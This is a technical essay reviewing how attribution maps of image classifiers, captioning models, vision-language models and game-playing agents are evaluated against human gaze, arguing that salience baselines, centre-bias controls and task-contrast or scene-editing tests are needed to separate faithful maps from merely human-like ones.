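Researchers rarely have an independent record of which parts of an image a network used, so many score an attribution map by how well it agrees with where people look. Agreement can show that a map is human-like, but it is weak evidence that the map is faithful to what the network used, because people also look at what stands out.

### Human-like maps and faithful maps

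Suppose a network relies on the yellow sign to label the heron photograph. A map that highlights the bird would match where most birdwatchers look but would be wrong about what the network used. A faithful map would highlight the sign, and it might also match human gaze, since people tend to glance at bright signs with writing on them.

Plausibility is the usual term for how convincing a map looks to people. *EvalAttAI* (2023) warns that a plausible map can misrepresent the features a model uses. In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023), Liu, Zhang and colleagues tuned the way a method combines a network's activations and gradients so that its maps resembled human attention maps as closely as possible. For image classifiers, this tuning made the maps more plausible but less faithful to the model, as measured by deleting or inserting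 the highest-scoring areas. For object detectors, which locate every car or person in a scene, it improved both plausibility and faithfulness.

Another of their results casts doubt on the faithfulness measure. On driving scenes, maps of where people looked while searching for vehicles generally scored higher for faithfulness than gradient-based maps of the detectors, even though the human maps contain no information about the detectors. The human maps probably scored well because people searching for vehicles look at vehicles, and deleting a vehicle from the image stops a detector from finding it.

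A gaze study therefore needs two controls, a salience model and a blob at the image centre. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026), which tests programs that predict gaze, reports each program's margin over such a blob and its shuffled AUC. These controls don't cover everything that attracts the eye. According to *Why We Look Where We Look* (Murlidaran, Wen and colleagues, 2026), people with no task also look at other people, text, and objects that someone in the scene is holding or looking at.

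Without these controls, a gain in human-likeness is hard to interpret. In *Human-inspired Explanations for Vision Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks*, Panda, Tiezzi and colleagues (2024) propose FovEx, an attribution method that imitates the eye's sharp central vision. They report that its maps match gaze much better than Grad-CAM's, with an NSS of 0.72 and an AUC of 70% on the MIT1003 photographs, but they compare it only with other attribution methods. Kümmerer and colleagues (2017) evaluated centre bias alone, which ignores the content of the photograph, on the same dataset and found an NSS of 1.22 and an AUC of almost 80%. Centre bias therefore appears to match gaze better than FovEx does, although the two papers may have prepared their maps differently.

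### Two studies of image classifiers

The largest early comparison is *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* (Langlois, Zhao and colleagues, 2021). It draws on 79 new experiments with 7,810 participants, but only 25 images, because each image needed over a hundred people. The researchers built six human maps per image. Three came from existing eye-tracking data, for free viewing, object search and a search for salient regions. The others came from ratings of how informative small patches were, a test of whether people noticed that a dot had moved, and a memory task in which one person's remembered dot position became the next person's starting point. A statistical summary of what the six maps share explained 53% of their variation.

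They then compared this summary with maps from a range of networks, after choosing the best amount of blur for each kind of map. The best predictor, with a correlation of 0.71, was guided backpropagation averaged over noisy copies of the image on AlexNet, one of the oldest networks in the study. On average, the correlation was 0.51 for methods based on guided backpropagation, 0.38 for attention modules built into the networks, and 0.27 for Grad-CAM and its relatives.

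So the most human-like maps came from a method whose maps Adebayo and colleagues had found nearly unchanged when they scrambled the network's weights. The choice of attribution method explained 36% of the variation in human-likeness, and the choice of architecture explained 25%. The training data explained only 1.5%, although some networks had learned to name objects and others to name scenes. We would expect this if the maps mostly reproduced the image, but it isn't proof, because networks trained on objects and on scenes may well learn many of the same features.

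The appendix includes two model-blind controls, GBVS and a second salience model, Boolean Map Saliency. Langlois and colleagues report that network maps predicted the human maps "just as well as" these models, and they present this as a success for the networks. The result is disappointing as evidence about the networks' reasons, because GBVS did as well without a network.

They also ran a causal test in which participants saw a greyscale photograph for 200 milliseconds with half of its area hidden, then chose words to describe it. Participants did better when the visible half was chosen using the network's map for that photograph than when it was chosen using a map for a different photograph. The benefit was larger for guided backpropagation than for Grad-CAM. This shows that the maps identify parts that people find useful. But the control masks came from the same network, so the test can't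 show that finding those parts requires a network. A comparison with masks made using GBVS would have tested that.

Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, asked how much the answer depends on what people do and what they look at. Twenty-five people sorted 60 photographs into six categories. In the first round they simply looked, in the second they deliberately looked at the areas that mattered for their choice, and in the third they drew an outline around those areas. The researchers compared the results with Grad-CAM maps from a scene classifier. This table shows how much the top 5% of each human map overlapped with the top 5% of the Grad-CAM map, where two random areas would overlap by about 0.05:

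| Photographs | Ordinary gaze | Deliberate gaze | Drawn outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouses and windmills | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Offices and dining rooms | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Deserts and wheat fields | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The same classifier and attribution method can thus look fairly human-like or hardly human-like at all, depending on the pictures and the instructions. The result also depends on how similarity is measured. For deserts and wheat fields, the drawn outlines overlapped with Grad-CAM about as much as expected by chance, but the correlation between the full maps was 0.55, as high as for lighthouses.

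The study used no salience model or other map made without reference to the network, and Müller and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not correct for centre bias. A lighthouse against the sky is conspicuous, so a salience model might have reproduced much of the first row. Müller and colleagues also point out that people can recognise the type of scene at a glance, without moving their eyes. Gaze is therefore an imperfect record even of what people used. Even when a gaze map and an attribution map highlight the same object, people may have relied on its shape and the network on its texture.

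### Four captioning models

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) used far better controls in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*. They trained four captioning models, one for each combination of two image encoders and two text decoders. The encoder was either a convolutional network (CNN) or a vision transformer (ViT). The decoder, which writes the caption word by word, was either a transformer or an LSTM, an older design that carries a running memory from one word to the next.

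The two tasks used the same 200 photographs, each with at least one person in it. In the Describe task, the models and 22 people described the scene. In the Social task, the models and 27 other people said what someone in the picture was paying attention to. The attribution maps were the decoder's attention weights over a 14 by 14 grid of patches, averaged over the words of the caption. The transformer decoder had 32 sets of these weights, called heads, and the researchers used whichever head best matched human gaze, checking the choice on held-out images.

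They computed the Spearman correlation between each map and each person's fixation map, then divided by the agreement between one person and another. That human ceiling is low, at 0.27 for Social and 0.25 for Describe, because a single viewer fixates only a few places. The table gives percentages of the ceiling, before and after a partial correlation that controls for where people look on the other photographs:

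| Map | Describe | Describe, centre removed | Social | Social, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-LSTM | 89% | 54% | 89% | 68% |
| ViT-LSTM | 83% | 63% | 81% | 66% |
| CNN-transformer | 61% | 48% | 74% | 54% |
| ViT-transformer | 48% | 36% | 57% | 52% |
| Itti-Koch | 42% | 41% | 37% | 35% |
| GBVS | 92% | 21% | 76% | 20% |
| Spectral residual | 77% | 72% | 68% | 60% |
| Sobel edges | 80% | 66% | 67% | 53% |
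| Average gaze on other photographs | 94% | −3% | 74% | −2% |
| Outlines of the people | 80% | 72% | 98% | 92% |

The CNN-LSTM model's figure of 89% is weaker evidence of human-like attention than it sounds. In the Describe task, the model did not beat GBVS, and the average of where people looked on other photographs did better than any of the four models. GBVS produces almost the same map as that average, with a correlation of 0.93. Once the centre is removed, GBVS falls to about a fifth of the ceiling, while spectral residual and the Sobel filter score higher than all four models in the Describe task.

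The baselines had one advantage in this table, because Christian and colleagues gave each salience model and edge map its best amount of blur but left the vision models' maps unblurred. With its own best blur, CNN-LSTM rises to 93% in the Describe task, about level with GBVS. Blurring might also close the small gap between ViT-LSTM and the Sobel filter after centre removal. Reversing the result for spectral residual would take a larger change.

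The Social task is more favourable to the models. CNN-LSTM beat all three salience models, and both LSTM models stayed ahead of the salience models after centre removal. CNN-LSTM's map must therefore contain information that the salience models miss. That information may be little more than the location of people, since a plain outline of the people in the photograph did even better, at 98%.

### Almost uniform maps

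The two LSTM models' maps correlated most strongly with human gaze, but their attention was spread almost evenly over the picture. The researchers measured the spread with the entropy $H$ of the attention weights, scaled so that 1 means perfectly uniform. The effective number of patches is $196^H$. For the LSTM models, $H$ was about 0.999, or 195 of the 196 patches. Human gaze covered the equivalent of about 18 patches in the Social task and 26 in the Describe task.

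A nearly uniform map can have a high Spearman correlation with gaze because Spearman uses only the order of the weights. A patch with a weight of 0.00511 ranks above one with 0.00510, just as 0.5 ranks above 0.001. Pearson correlation and NSS have the same problem because both rescale the map. Heatmap programs usually rescale it too, so they would show the tiny differences in vivid colours. Christian and colleagues add that a diffuse map may match gaze better because it covers the places people look at while exploring a picture. The weights alone don't show what the captions depended on, but weights this even give little reason to single out any patch.

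*HumanVQA* compares only how widely D-RISE maps and webcam gaze maps spread, not whether they overlap. Each gaze map averages data from just three to five people, and the paper presents the comparison as preliminary.

The LSTM maps also changed less between tasks than human gaze did. The correlation between the Social map and the Describe map of the same photograph was 0.75 for CNN-LSTM, 0.77 for ViT-LSTM and 0.66 for people. A salience model would have a correlation of 1, because its map doesn't depend on the task. The transformer models' maps matched gaze less well and changed much more between tasks, with correlations of about 0.35.

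The true effect of the task on human gaze may be smaller than it looks, because the two human maps came from different groups of people, and random differences between the groups lower the correlation. The researchers also trained each model further for the Social task, which changed its weights, so some of the change in the transformers' maps could be a side effect of that training. To show that a model's maps change in a human-like way, a study has to check whether each map fits gaze from its own task better than gaze from the other, since even a large change is not necessarily human-like.

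### Molmo and Qwen3.5

The appendix applies the same analysis to two much larger existing models, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B. Molmo reached 94% of the ceiling in the Describe task and 86% in the Social task. With the centre removed, it still reached 89% and 78%, well above every salience model. Qwen3.5 reached 66% and 76%, which fell to 32% and 54% with the centre removed.

Molmo's maps were also the most edge-like of any model in the study. Their correlation with the Sobel map was 0.45 in the Social task and 0.38 in the Describe task, against 0.04 to 0.29 for the four trained models. Qwen3.5's maps were barely correlated with edges, at 0.03 and 0.06. An auditor who ranked the two models by agreement with gaze would therefore choose Molmo, whose maps look more like an edge filter's. But Molmo's maps agreed with gaze more than the edge filter did, so edges don't fully explain the agreement,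 and people do look at things with edges. Resolution may account for part of the contrast between the models, since Qwen3.5's maps had only 8 by 8 cells and Molmo's had 28 by 28.

The researchers obtained these maps by choosing, from Molmo's 784 heads, the one that best matched human fixations. Cross-validation rules out a lucky fit to particular images, but this head may still have had little influence on the captions. The result shows that one of Molmo's heads computes something resembling human gaze. This is interesting for vision science but of limited use to an auditor who wants to know why the model wrote a particular caption.

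The same maps predicted brain activity in eight people who had viewed about a thousand other photographs in a scanner. In the early visual areas, the edge map predicted activity better than the four trained models' maps, and spectral residual did best. In later areas, which respond to objects, faces and bodies, the trained models' maps did better than edges or brightness. This is further evidence that the trained models' maps contain more than low-level structure, but it is not direct evidence of what the captions depended on.

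### Asking a model where it would look

Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, ran the check that the captioning study lacks. It gave Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, without retraining, the same photographs under two instructions. One was to search for an object, such as a bottle or a clock, and point to every place worth examining. The other was to view the photograph for a later memory test and point to the places that would draw attention. Two groups of ten people had already viewed the same scenes with similar instructions.

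The models replied with coordinates. Zhang collected 20 replies for each photograph and instruction, kept the first five points of each, and blurred them into a map in the same way as human fixations. There were 4,887 scenes. The target was present in 2,474 of them and absent from the other 2,413. These are the average Pearson correlations:

| Model and scenes | Search points, search gaze | Search points, free gaze | Free points, free gaze | Free points, search gaze |
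|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, target present | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 4, target present | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-VL, target absent | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 4, target absent | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

In every row, points from the search instruction fit search gaze better than free-viewing gaze, and points from the free-viewing instruction do the reverse. A salience model could not produce this reversal, because its map of the photograph is the same under both instructions.

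The crossover is not very surprising when the target is present, because people searching for a stop sign look at it and a model that can find the sign will point to it. Target-absent scenes are a harder test because the model has no visible target to point to. Each scene was a plausible setting for the target, so people could not rule the target out from the type of scene. For a buffet table without a bottle, for example, Qwen3-VL suggested the area behind a stack of plates. The crossover remains in these scenes, although the correlation with search gaze drops to 0.45 and 0.40.

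Zhang also made contrast maps by subtracting each free-viewing map from the search map for the same photograph. The subtraction removes whatever the two maps share, much as subtracting one class's attribution map from another's does. The correlation between the model's contrast map and the human one averaged 0.53 for Qwen3-VL and 0.49 for Gemma 4 when the target was present, and 0.31 and 0.25 when it was absent. The correlation was above zero in 87% to 99% of the photographs, depending on the model and the type of scene.

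Part of this agreement could come from centre bias. In the target-absent scenes, people looked nearer the middle during free viewing than during search, and the models' points had a centre bias only under the free-viewing instruction. Both contrast maps would then tend to be low in the middle whatever the photograph showed. Zhang tested the average correlation against zero, which doesn't separate this effect from agreement about the scene. Comparing each model's contrast map with human contrast maps from *other* photographs would separate the two. I expect some agreement would remain, but how much is unknown.

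### Internal attention weights, and what a named point is

Zhang repeated the comparison with maps built from the models' attention weights. For the search instruction, these maps show how strongly the target word drew on each part of the image, beyond what the rest of the prompt did. For free viewing, they use the word "remember" instead. The crossover appeared again in both models and both kinds of scene, but most of the correlations were lower:

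| Model and scenes | Search weights, search gaze | Search weights, free gaze | Free weights, free gaze | Free weights, search gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, target present | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 4, target present | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-VL, target absent | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4, target absent | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

The search weights matched search gaze only weakly in the target-absent scenes, where the points gave the most interesting result. The procedure also favoured agreement with people, because Zhang chose the layers for the search maps by their correlation with human fixations on 54 pilot images. Zhang used different layers for the two instructions, so some of the difference between the search and free-viewing maps may come from the layers.

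The points are the model's output in answer to a question about where to look, not attribution maps, though one could compute an attribution map for them too. For instance, when Qwen3-VL outputs a point in the area behind the plates, the output may depend on the cakes and the table, which show that the scene is a buffet. If so, a faithful map for that answer would highlight those objects and match neither the point nor human gaze.

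In its written reasoning about scenes without the target, Qwen3-VL often stated that the target was missing before listing places where such an object might be. The list therefore can't be a record of how it reached that conclusion. Zhang cautions that such reasoning may not be faithful to the model's computation, and that human-like behaviour does not imply a human-like mechanism.

### Why a change with the task counts for more

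A simple model shows how overall similarity can mislead. Let $S$ be the part of human gaze that depends only on the photograph, and $G_1$ and $G_2$ the parts that depend on each of two tasks. The human maps are $S + G_1$ and $S + G_2$. Give $S$ a variance of 4 and each $G$ a variance of 1, and assume that all the parts are uncorrelated. Now compare two attribution methods, each of which adds fresh noise of variance 1 to every map:

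| Attribution map for task $t$ | Correlation with gaze | Correlation between contrast maps |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ + noise | 0.80 | 0 |
| $G_t$ + noise | 0.32 | 0.71 |

The first method copies the salience of the photograph and looks far more human-like. Only the second contains any information about the task.

Real data show a similar split. On Zhang's photographs, DeepGaze II had a correlation of 0.46 with free-viewing gaze, almost the same as Qwen3-VL's 0.48. When people searched for a target that was present, the correlations were 0.24 for DeepGaze II and 0.73 for Qwen3-VL. Free viewing alone would not have distinguished DeepGaze II, which ignores the task, from Qwen3-VL, which responds to it.

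In *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps*, Wen, Skaza and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a scene's meaning with 18 pairs of photographs that look alike but show different events. For each pair, they correlated the human gaze map of one photograph with that of the other, and did the same with each model's maps. The median correlation was 0.25 for human gaze, 0.78 for Itti-Koch, 0.90 for GBVS and 0.95 for a newer version of DeepGaze. Although this DeepGaze's paired maps were the most alike of the four, it was among the best at picking out the object that people looked at longest.

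The paper's own method, AUTO-SUM, removes one object at a time and scores it by how much a language model's description of the scene changes. Two versions had median correlations of 0.50 and 0.55, closer to the human figure. The maps give each object a single score, so small differences in the objects' outlines may lower the correlation a little. Like other occlusion methods, AUTO-SUM can also underrate objects that matter together. If a birthday scene contains a cake, candles and party hats, removing any one of them may leave the description unchanged, so all three get low scores even though the description depends on them together.

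If a map shifts with the task as human gaze does, it must reflect more than what stands out in the photograph. Overall similarity to gaze can't show this. Such a map may still be unfaithful, because an attention head can respond to the instruction without affecting the answer. A faithful map can also match human gaze poorly. Suppose a network recognises herons by the yellow sign, and the question changes from the weather to the species of bird. People would shift their gaze from the sky to the bird, while a faithful map would shift from the sky to the sign.

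## Game-playing agents tested against a salience model

Video games allow tests that photographs don't, because the score measures how well the model is doing, researchers can save copies of the model throughout training, and the game program can redraw a scene with one object moved. The models here are reinforcement learning agents, which are neural networks that take screen frames as input, output an action, and are trained to earn more points. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compared the attribution maps of such agents with human gaze and with the Itti-Koch salience model as training progressed.

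### Blurring one spot at a time

The attribution method comes from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. It blurs a small spot of the frame and records how much the network's output changes. Let $I$ be the frame, $B$ a blurred copy of it, and $M$ a mask that is largest at the chosen location and fades to zero around it. The altered frame and the score of the location are

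$$\Phi = I + M \odot (B - I), \qquad S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\pi_u(I) - \pi_u(\Phi)\big\|^2$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $\pi_u$ lists the network's raw scores for all the actions. Guo and colleagues computed $S$ at every fifth pixel and rescaled each map to add up to 1.

The term $B - I$ is the difference between each pixel and its surroundings. On a flat background it is zero, so the location scores zero whatever the network has learned. For a simple network that multiplies the pixels by independent random weights, the expected score is

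$$\mathbb{E}[S] \;\propto\; \sum_p M_p^2\,(B_p - I_p)^2$$

This is a map of local contrast, much like those in the intensity-contrast model. Real untrained networks are more complicated, but their maps can only highlight places where blurring changes the image.

Training can still change the map a great deal. Greydanus and colleagues showed this in three games by adding a few grey "hint" pixels to the top of every frame. For one group of agents, the pixels encoded the move that an expert agent would probably make. For a control group, their values were random. Both groups learned to predict the expert's moves and played at least as well as the human baseline. Their maps differed clearly, and only the first group's highlighted the hints. Contrast can't explain this, because both groups had hint pixels in their frames. The design is right for this question, although the evidence consists of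 example maps without similarity scores.

### Six games and three reference maps

Guo and colleagues used PPO, a common algorithm, to train agents on Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man, Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest. For each game, they took 100 frames from a trained agent's play. They computed maps for the same frames from saved copies of the network, averaging over five agents that differed only in random seed.

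Human players rarely reach the same game states as an agent, so the researchers trained a separate network to predict human gaze. Its training data came from expert players who advanced the game almost frame by frame, which gave them time to look carefully. On new data, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.562 with real gaze. The other reference maps came from two controls that did not use the agent. These were the Itti-Koch salience model and optical flow, which measures how fast each part of the picture moves between frames.

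Before any training, the agents' maps had an average correlation of 0.170 with predicted human gaze. After training it was 0.320. Guo and colleagues also correlated the similarity with the agent's game score across ten stages of training:

| Game | Similarity to gaze | Similarity to motion | Similarity to Itti-Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.664 | 0.641 | −0.661 |
| Freeway | 0.878 | 0.765 | −0.078 |
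| Frostbite | 0.791 | −0.087 | 0.688 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.910 | 0.819 | −0.586 |
| Seaquest | 0.824 | −0.116 | −0.653 |
| Average | 0.813 | 0.404 | −0.258 |

Montezuma's Revenge is missing because its agents never scored a point. In the other five games, the maps became more like human gaze as the agents improved, and in three they clearly became less like the Itti-Koch map. Guo and colleagues conclude that image features drive attention early in training and that rewards then reshape it.

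Frostbite is an exception, since its maps became more like Itti-Koch maps as the score rose. But by KL divergence, Frostbite had the strongest trend in the opposite direction, at −0.900, compared with an average of −0.688 over the games. KL divergence penalises empty areas heavily, so a map that narrows to one or two objects during training will score as less similar to a diffuse salience map, even if those objects are the most conspicuous on the screen.

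### What the untrained networks reveal

The figure of 0.170 comes from untrained networks, so it can't reflect learned reasons. The frames, the blur method and the untrained architecture together produce that level of agreement. It is more than half of the trained agents' 0.320, but that doesn't mean that half of the trained maps is image structure. With training, the share of variation in common with gaze rose from about 3% to 10%. Someone who saw only the 0.320 couldn't tell how much agreement there was without training.

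The rise is evidence that learning affects the maps, because the frames stayed the same. The average correlation of 0.924 between agents with different seeds is weaker evidence, because maps that all copied the frame would also correlate.

It is less clear that the maps moved away from low-level structure in general. Itti-Koch suppresses features that repeat across the picture, such as the rows of bricks in Breakout or the dots in Ms. Pac-Man, but the blur method doesn't. The maps could therefore become less like Itti-Koch while keeping much of their resemblance to plain local contrast. Comparing them with the intensity-contrast model, or with the sum in the formula above, would have been a useful extra control.

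### A trend is not a faithful map

The correlation of 0.813 is weaker support for the maps than it seems, because it describes a trend over training. Game scores rise with practice, so anything else that rises steadily will correlate with them, however small the rise. If the similarity to gaze had risen from 0.170 to only 0.180, with the same pattern across the ten stages, its correlation with game score would still have been 0.813. A map made up almost entirely of local contrast, with a small part that grows more human-like, could produce the same result.

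The trend is also an average over 100 frames, so the maps for some frames may have become less human-like. Even a map that closely matches gaze may not be faithful.

In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, Guo and colleagues found that the maps resembled human gaze more in frames just before the agent lost a life than in ordinary frames. They infer that the agent attended to the right objects but chose the wrong action. That may be right, but it assumes that the maps are faithful. When a ghost is about to catch Pac-Man, two contrasting shapes are close together where a person would look, and a contrast map would highlight them too. Running Itti-Koch on the same two sets of frames would have tested whether contrast explains the closer match to gaze. Guo and colleagues caution that attribution maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for establishing causes, and they recommend testing those hypotheses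 by changing the game.

### Editing the game instead of the pixels

That advice comes from Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They first surveyed how researchers use attribution maps for game-playing agents. Out of 90 papers, they found 11 that used the maps to support claims about an agent, 46 claims in all. Of these, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only 3 were tested with an additional experiment. One of those experiments added a pellet next to a route that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had learned. The agent ignored the pellet, which supported the claim that it had memorised its moves. Other claims were hard to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

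Atrey and colleagues then ran their own tests, using versions of the games whose underlying state they could edit. Moving an object and letting the game redraw the screen produces a normal frame, although possibly one the agent has never encountered, whereas blurring produces a frame the game could never display.

Their clearest example is Amidar, in which the player covers a maze while avoiding enemies. The agent's maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own character. An observer might conclude that the agent used the score to keep track of its route, since the game is deterministic and the same moves always lead to the same points. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways and ran 50 samples of each. They recorded how much the reward and the attribution to the score display departed from the unedited game, then correlated the two departures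 over 1,000 time steps. These are the results for a method that masks whole objects:

| Edit to the displayed score | Correlation between the two departures |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Changed to a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Held at one number | 0.041 |
| Started at 3,000 and counted down | 0.119 |

All four edits changed the agent's rewards, usually because it died earlier. The attribution to the score display hardly changed. For the blur method, all four correlations were between −0.10 and −0.02.

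This result partly supports the maps. Editing the number changed the agent's play, so the agent used the display and the maps correctly highlighted it. The maps could not show how the agent used it, or whether a particular number would help or harm its play. The edits may also have disrupted play simply because they were unfamiliar to the agent, especially a score that counts down from 3,000.

In Breakout, Greydanus and colleagues saw that once their maps highlighted the tunnelling location, they kept highlighting it. The explanation was that the agent had learned to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks sideways, which should not matter to an agent that recognises tunnels. The attribution to the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the other side as well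 did not restore the original pattern. This is evidence against the agent having a general skill of aiming at tunnels. The original map could still be right, because an agent that had learned about tunnels in only one place should produce a different map when the tunnel moves.

### Scoring only the chosen action

The blur method adds up changes in the scores of all the actions, so it can highlight a region that doesn't affect which action the agent takes. In a chess example from *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019), a program moves its bishop to trap two enemy pieces, and its queen plays no part in the plan. Older methods highlight the queen because removing it makes every move worse.

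Their method, SARFA, first converts the action values into shares with the softmax function. It then measures two things when part of the input is altered. The drop in the chosen action's share, $\Delta p$, shows whether the alteration affects that action specifically. The KL divergence $D$ shows how much the other actions change relative to one another, and a large value lowers the score:

$$S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D}$$

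Suppose a Breakout agent values left, stay and right at 2, 1 and 0, and therefore moves left. The table compares SARFA with half the sum of squared changes, as in the blur method:

| Blurred region | Values afterwards | All actions | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score display | 1, 0, −1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Ball | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Object on the right | 2, 1, 2 | 2.0 | 0.36 |

Blurring the score display lowers all the values equally, so SARFA removes it from the map. This deals with one kind of generic sensitivity, much as subtracting the map for another class does for a classifier. In the third row, blurring the object leaves the value of moving left unchanged but raises the value of moving right. $K$ is meant to discount this sort of effect, but here it barely lowers the SARFA score.

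SARFA's scores also depend on contrast. Blurring doesn't change a flat region, so the region still scores zero, and in an untrained network a bright shape is likely to affect some actions more than others.

Most of the evidence from Puri and colleagues comes from chess, where SARFA removes pieces and contrast plays no role. Forty players solved 72% of puzzles with SARFA maps, 57% without a map and 41% with maps from the all-action method, which shows that SARFA maps help people find good moves. For Atari games, the paper gives only example pictures.

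In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran more direct randomisation tests on agents for four games, with 1,000 frames each. Maps from the original blur method depended little on the weights of the output layer, which largely determine the action. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference, but scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend far more on those weights. Guo and colleagues used the version that scores all actions, so their maps may reflect what disturbs the network in general more than why it chose a particular action.

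### Following attribution through training

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (November 2025), Beylier, Selder and colleagues studied how attribution changes during training. They used LRP and added up the scores within each object, such as the ball, the paddle or the bricks, to get a profile of how attribution divides between objects. They computed this profile on the same 50 frames throughout training, and they argue that this helps to separate learning from the "edge detector effect".

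The contrast of the sprites (the small shapes that make up the game's objects) stays fixed, so any change in the attribution profile must come from the network's weights. But if the bricks receive 60% of the attribution, we can't tell from the fixed frames how much of that they would receive just for being large and colourful. In one of the paper's experiments, doubling the size of the ball gave it substantially more attribution before training had begun. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that LRP may be sensitive to such properties. The study doesn't include an Itti-Koch or Sobel profile of the same frames, which would have provided a reference level.

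The choice of LRP rule adds to the doubt, because the game experiments used the version that passes back only positive contributions. Sixt and colleagues had shown that this version can produce maps that depend little on the network's output. The game-playing networks are shallow, which should limit the problem, and the study repeated its main comparisons with the gradient, SmoothGrad and the blur method.

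Their comparisons between agents are stronger evidence. In Breakout, the maps put about 60% of the attribution on the bricks for agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which store and reuse past experience, and about 20% for agents trained with PPO and a similar algorithm, A2C. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score during much of training, while the PPO and A2C agents played about as well as before. Both groups saw the same bricks, so the bricks' contrast can't explain why the groups differed. The colour change also gave independent evidence of what the agents used, which Guo's study lacked.

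A version of Pong with two balls comes even closer to the ideal experiment. In one variant only the first ball earned rewards, while in the other both did, and the agent earned a point each time it hit the second ball. The variants had the same visual design, but attribution was higher on the first ball for agents trained with only that ball rewarded, and higher on the second for agents trained with both rewarded. When the agents could reach only one ball, they usually went for the one with the higher attribution.

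Beylier and colleagues also swapped the balls' colours, and the pattern remained. They take this to confirm that the preference is not a response to low-level cues. But one ball is light grey and the other yellow, and the program converts each frame to greyscale before the agent receives it. The standard conversion gives the two balls brightness values of about 236 and 226 out of 255, so the swap barely changes the input. The different rewards are much better evidence of learned relevance than the colour swap.

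### Bright shapes on plain backgrounds

Atari games make it hard to tell image salience from relevance because the two usually coincide. In Pong, the screen contains little except the paddles, ball, walls and scores, all drawn as bright shapes on a plain background. Almost every edge belongs to an object, and most of the objects matter to the game. Many of them also move, so a motion map will highlight them too.

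Some common checks therefore favour methods that copy contrast. In the custom Pong games, Beylier and colleagues found that LRP assigned more of its scores to objects than the other three methods, which assigned over 60% to the background. They treat this as a reason to use LRP, but a Laplace filter would do very well on the same check because it doesn't respond to a plain background.

Tests that hide pixels have a similar weakness. Huber and colleagues hid the whole frame with either black, which is close to the background colour in most of these games, or random noise. They then uncovered the highest-scoring pixels first and measured how quickly the chosen action regained its advantage over the others. In Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA scored 1.7 with black, and a random map scored 0.06. With noise, SARFA scored −0.74, below the random map's −0.22. The black version resembles erasing the sprites and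 putting them back, so an edge filter might also do well on it, but the study compared the methods only with random maps.

The agents themselves may learn to rely on contrast. Selder, Beylier and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Bias in Simulated Users*, trained 247 agents to point at or follow objects with a simulated arm, varying the brightness of the objects and the background. Agents trained with black often performed well but failed after small changes in brightness. One explanation they suggest is that the agents learned to treat every pixel above zero as an object. A faithful map for such an agent would look much like a contrast map, so its resemblance to a salience model would accurately reflect what the agent relies on.

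## Auditing robots and web agents

Suppose a robot arm is told to "pick up the bowl" from a table with an orange bowl and a grey bottle on it. The arm moves towards the bowl, and the attribution map for that movement highlights the bowl. Because the bowl is also the most conspicuous thing on the table, an auditor can't tell from this map alone whether the bowl is highlighted because it guided the movement or only because it stands out.

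Suppose a robot is told to pick up a bowl, does so, and the attribution map highlights the bowl. The robot may be following the instruction while the map only highlights whatever stands out in the image. The map is then useless, because it will look just as reassuring when the robot goes wrong. Alternatively, the robot itself may reach for whatever stands out. The map could then be perfectly faithful, but the robot will fail if asked for a less conspicuous object, such as a bottle. The robot may also have learned to pick up the bowl on this table regardless of the instruction.

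A model-blind baseline helps to expose a map that copies the image, but it doesn't help to detect a robot that responds to whatever stands out. An auditor has to change the scene to detect such a robot, for instance by painting the bowl grey. Such changes are easier to make for agents than for most classifiers because simulators and web pages can be edited, as Atari games were for Atrey and colleagues. They also avoid the retraining that the watermark study needed.

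### Web pages with one item restyled

In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (January 2026), Yu, Yu and colleagues tested without attribution maps whether agents respond to visual prominence. They saved copies of five real pages: laptops on Amazon, headphones on eBay, hotels on Booking and on Expedia, and news articles on NPR. On each page they took the first item as the target and changed only its styling code, so its text stayed the same. The 48 variants covered background colour, text colour, font, font size, position on the page, size of the item's box, sharpness and order in the list.

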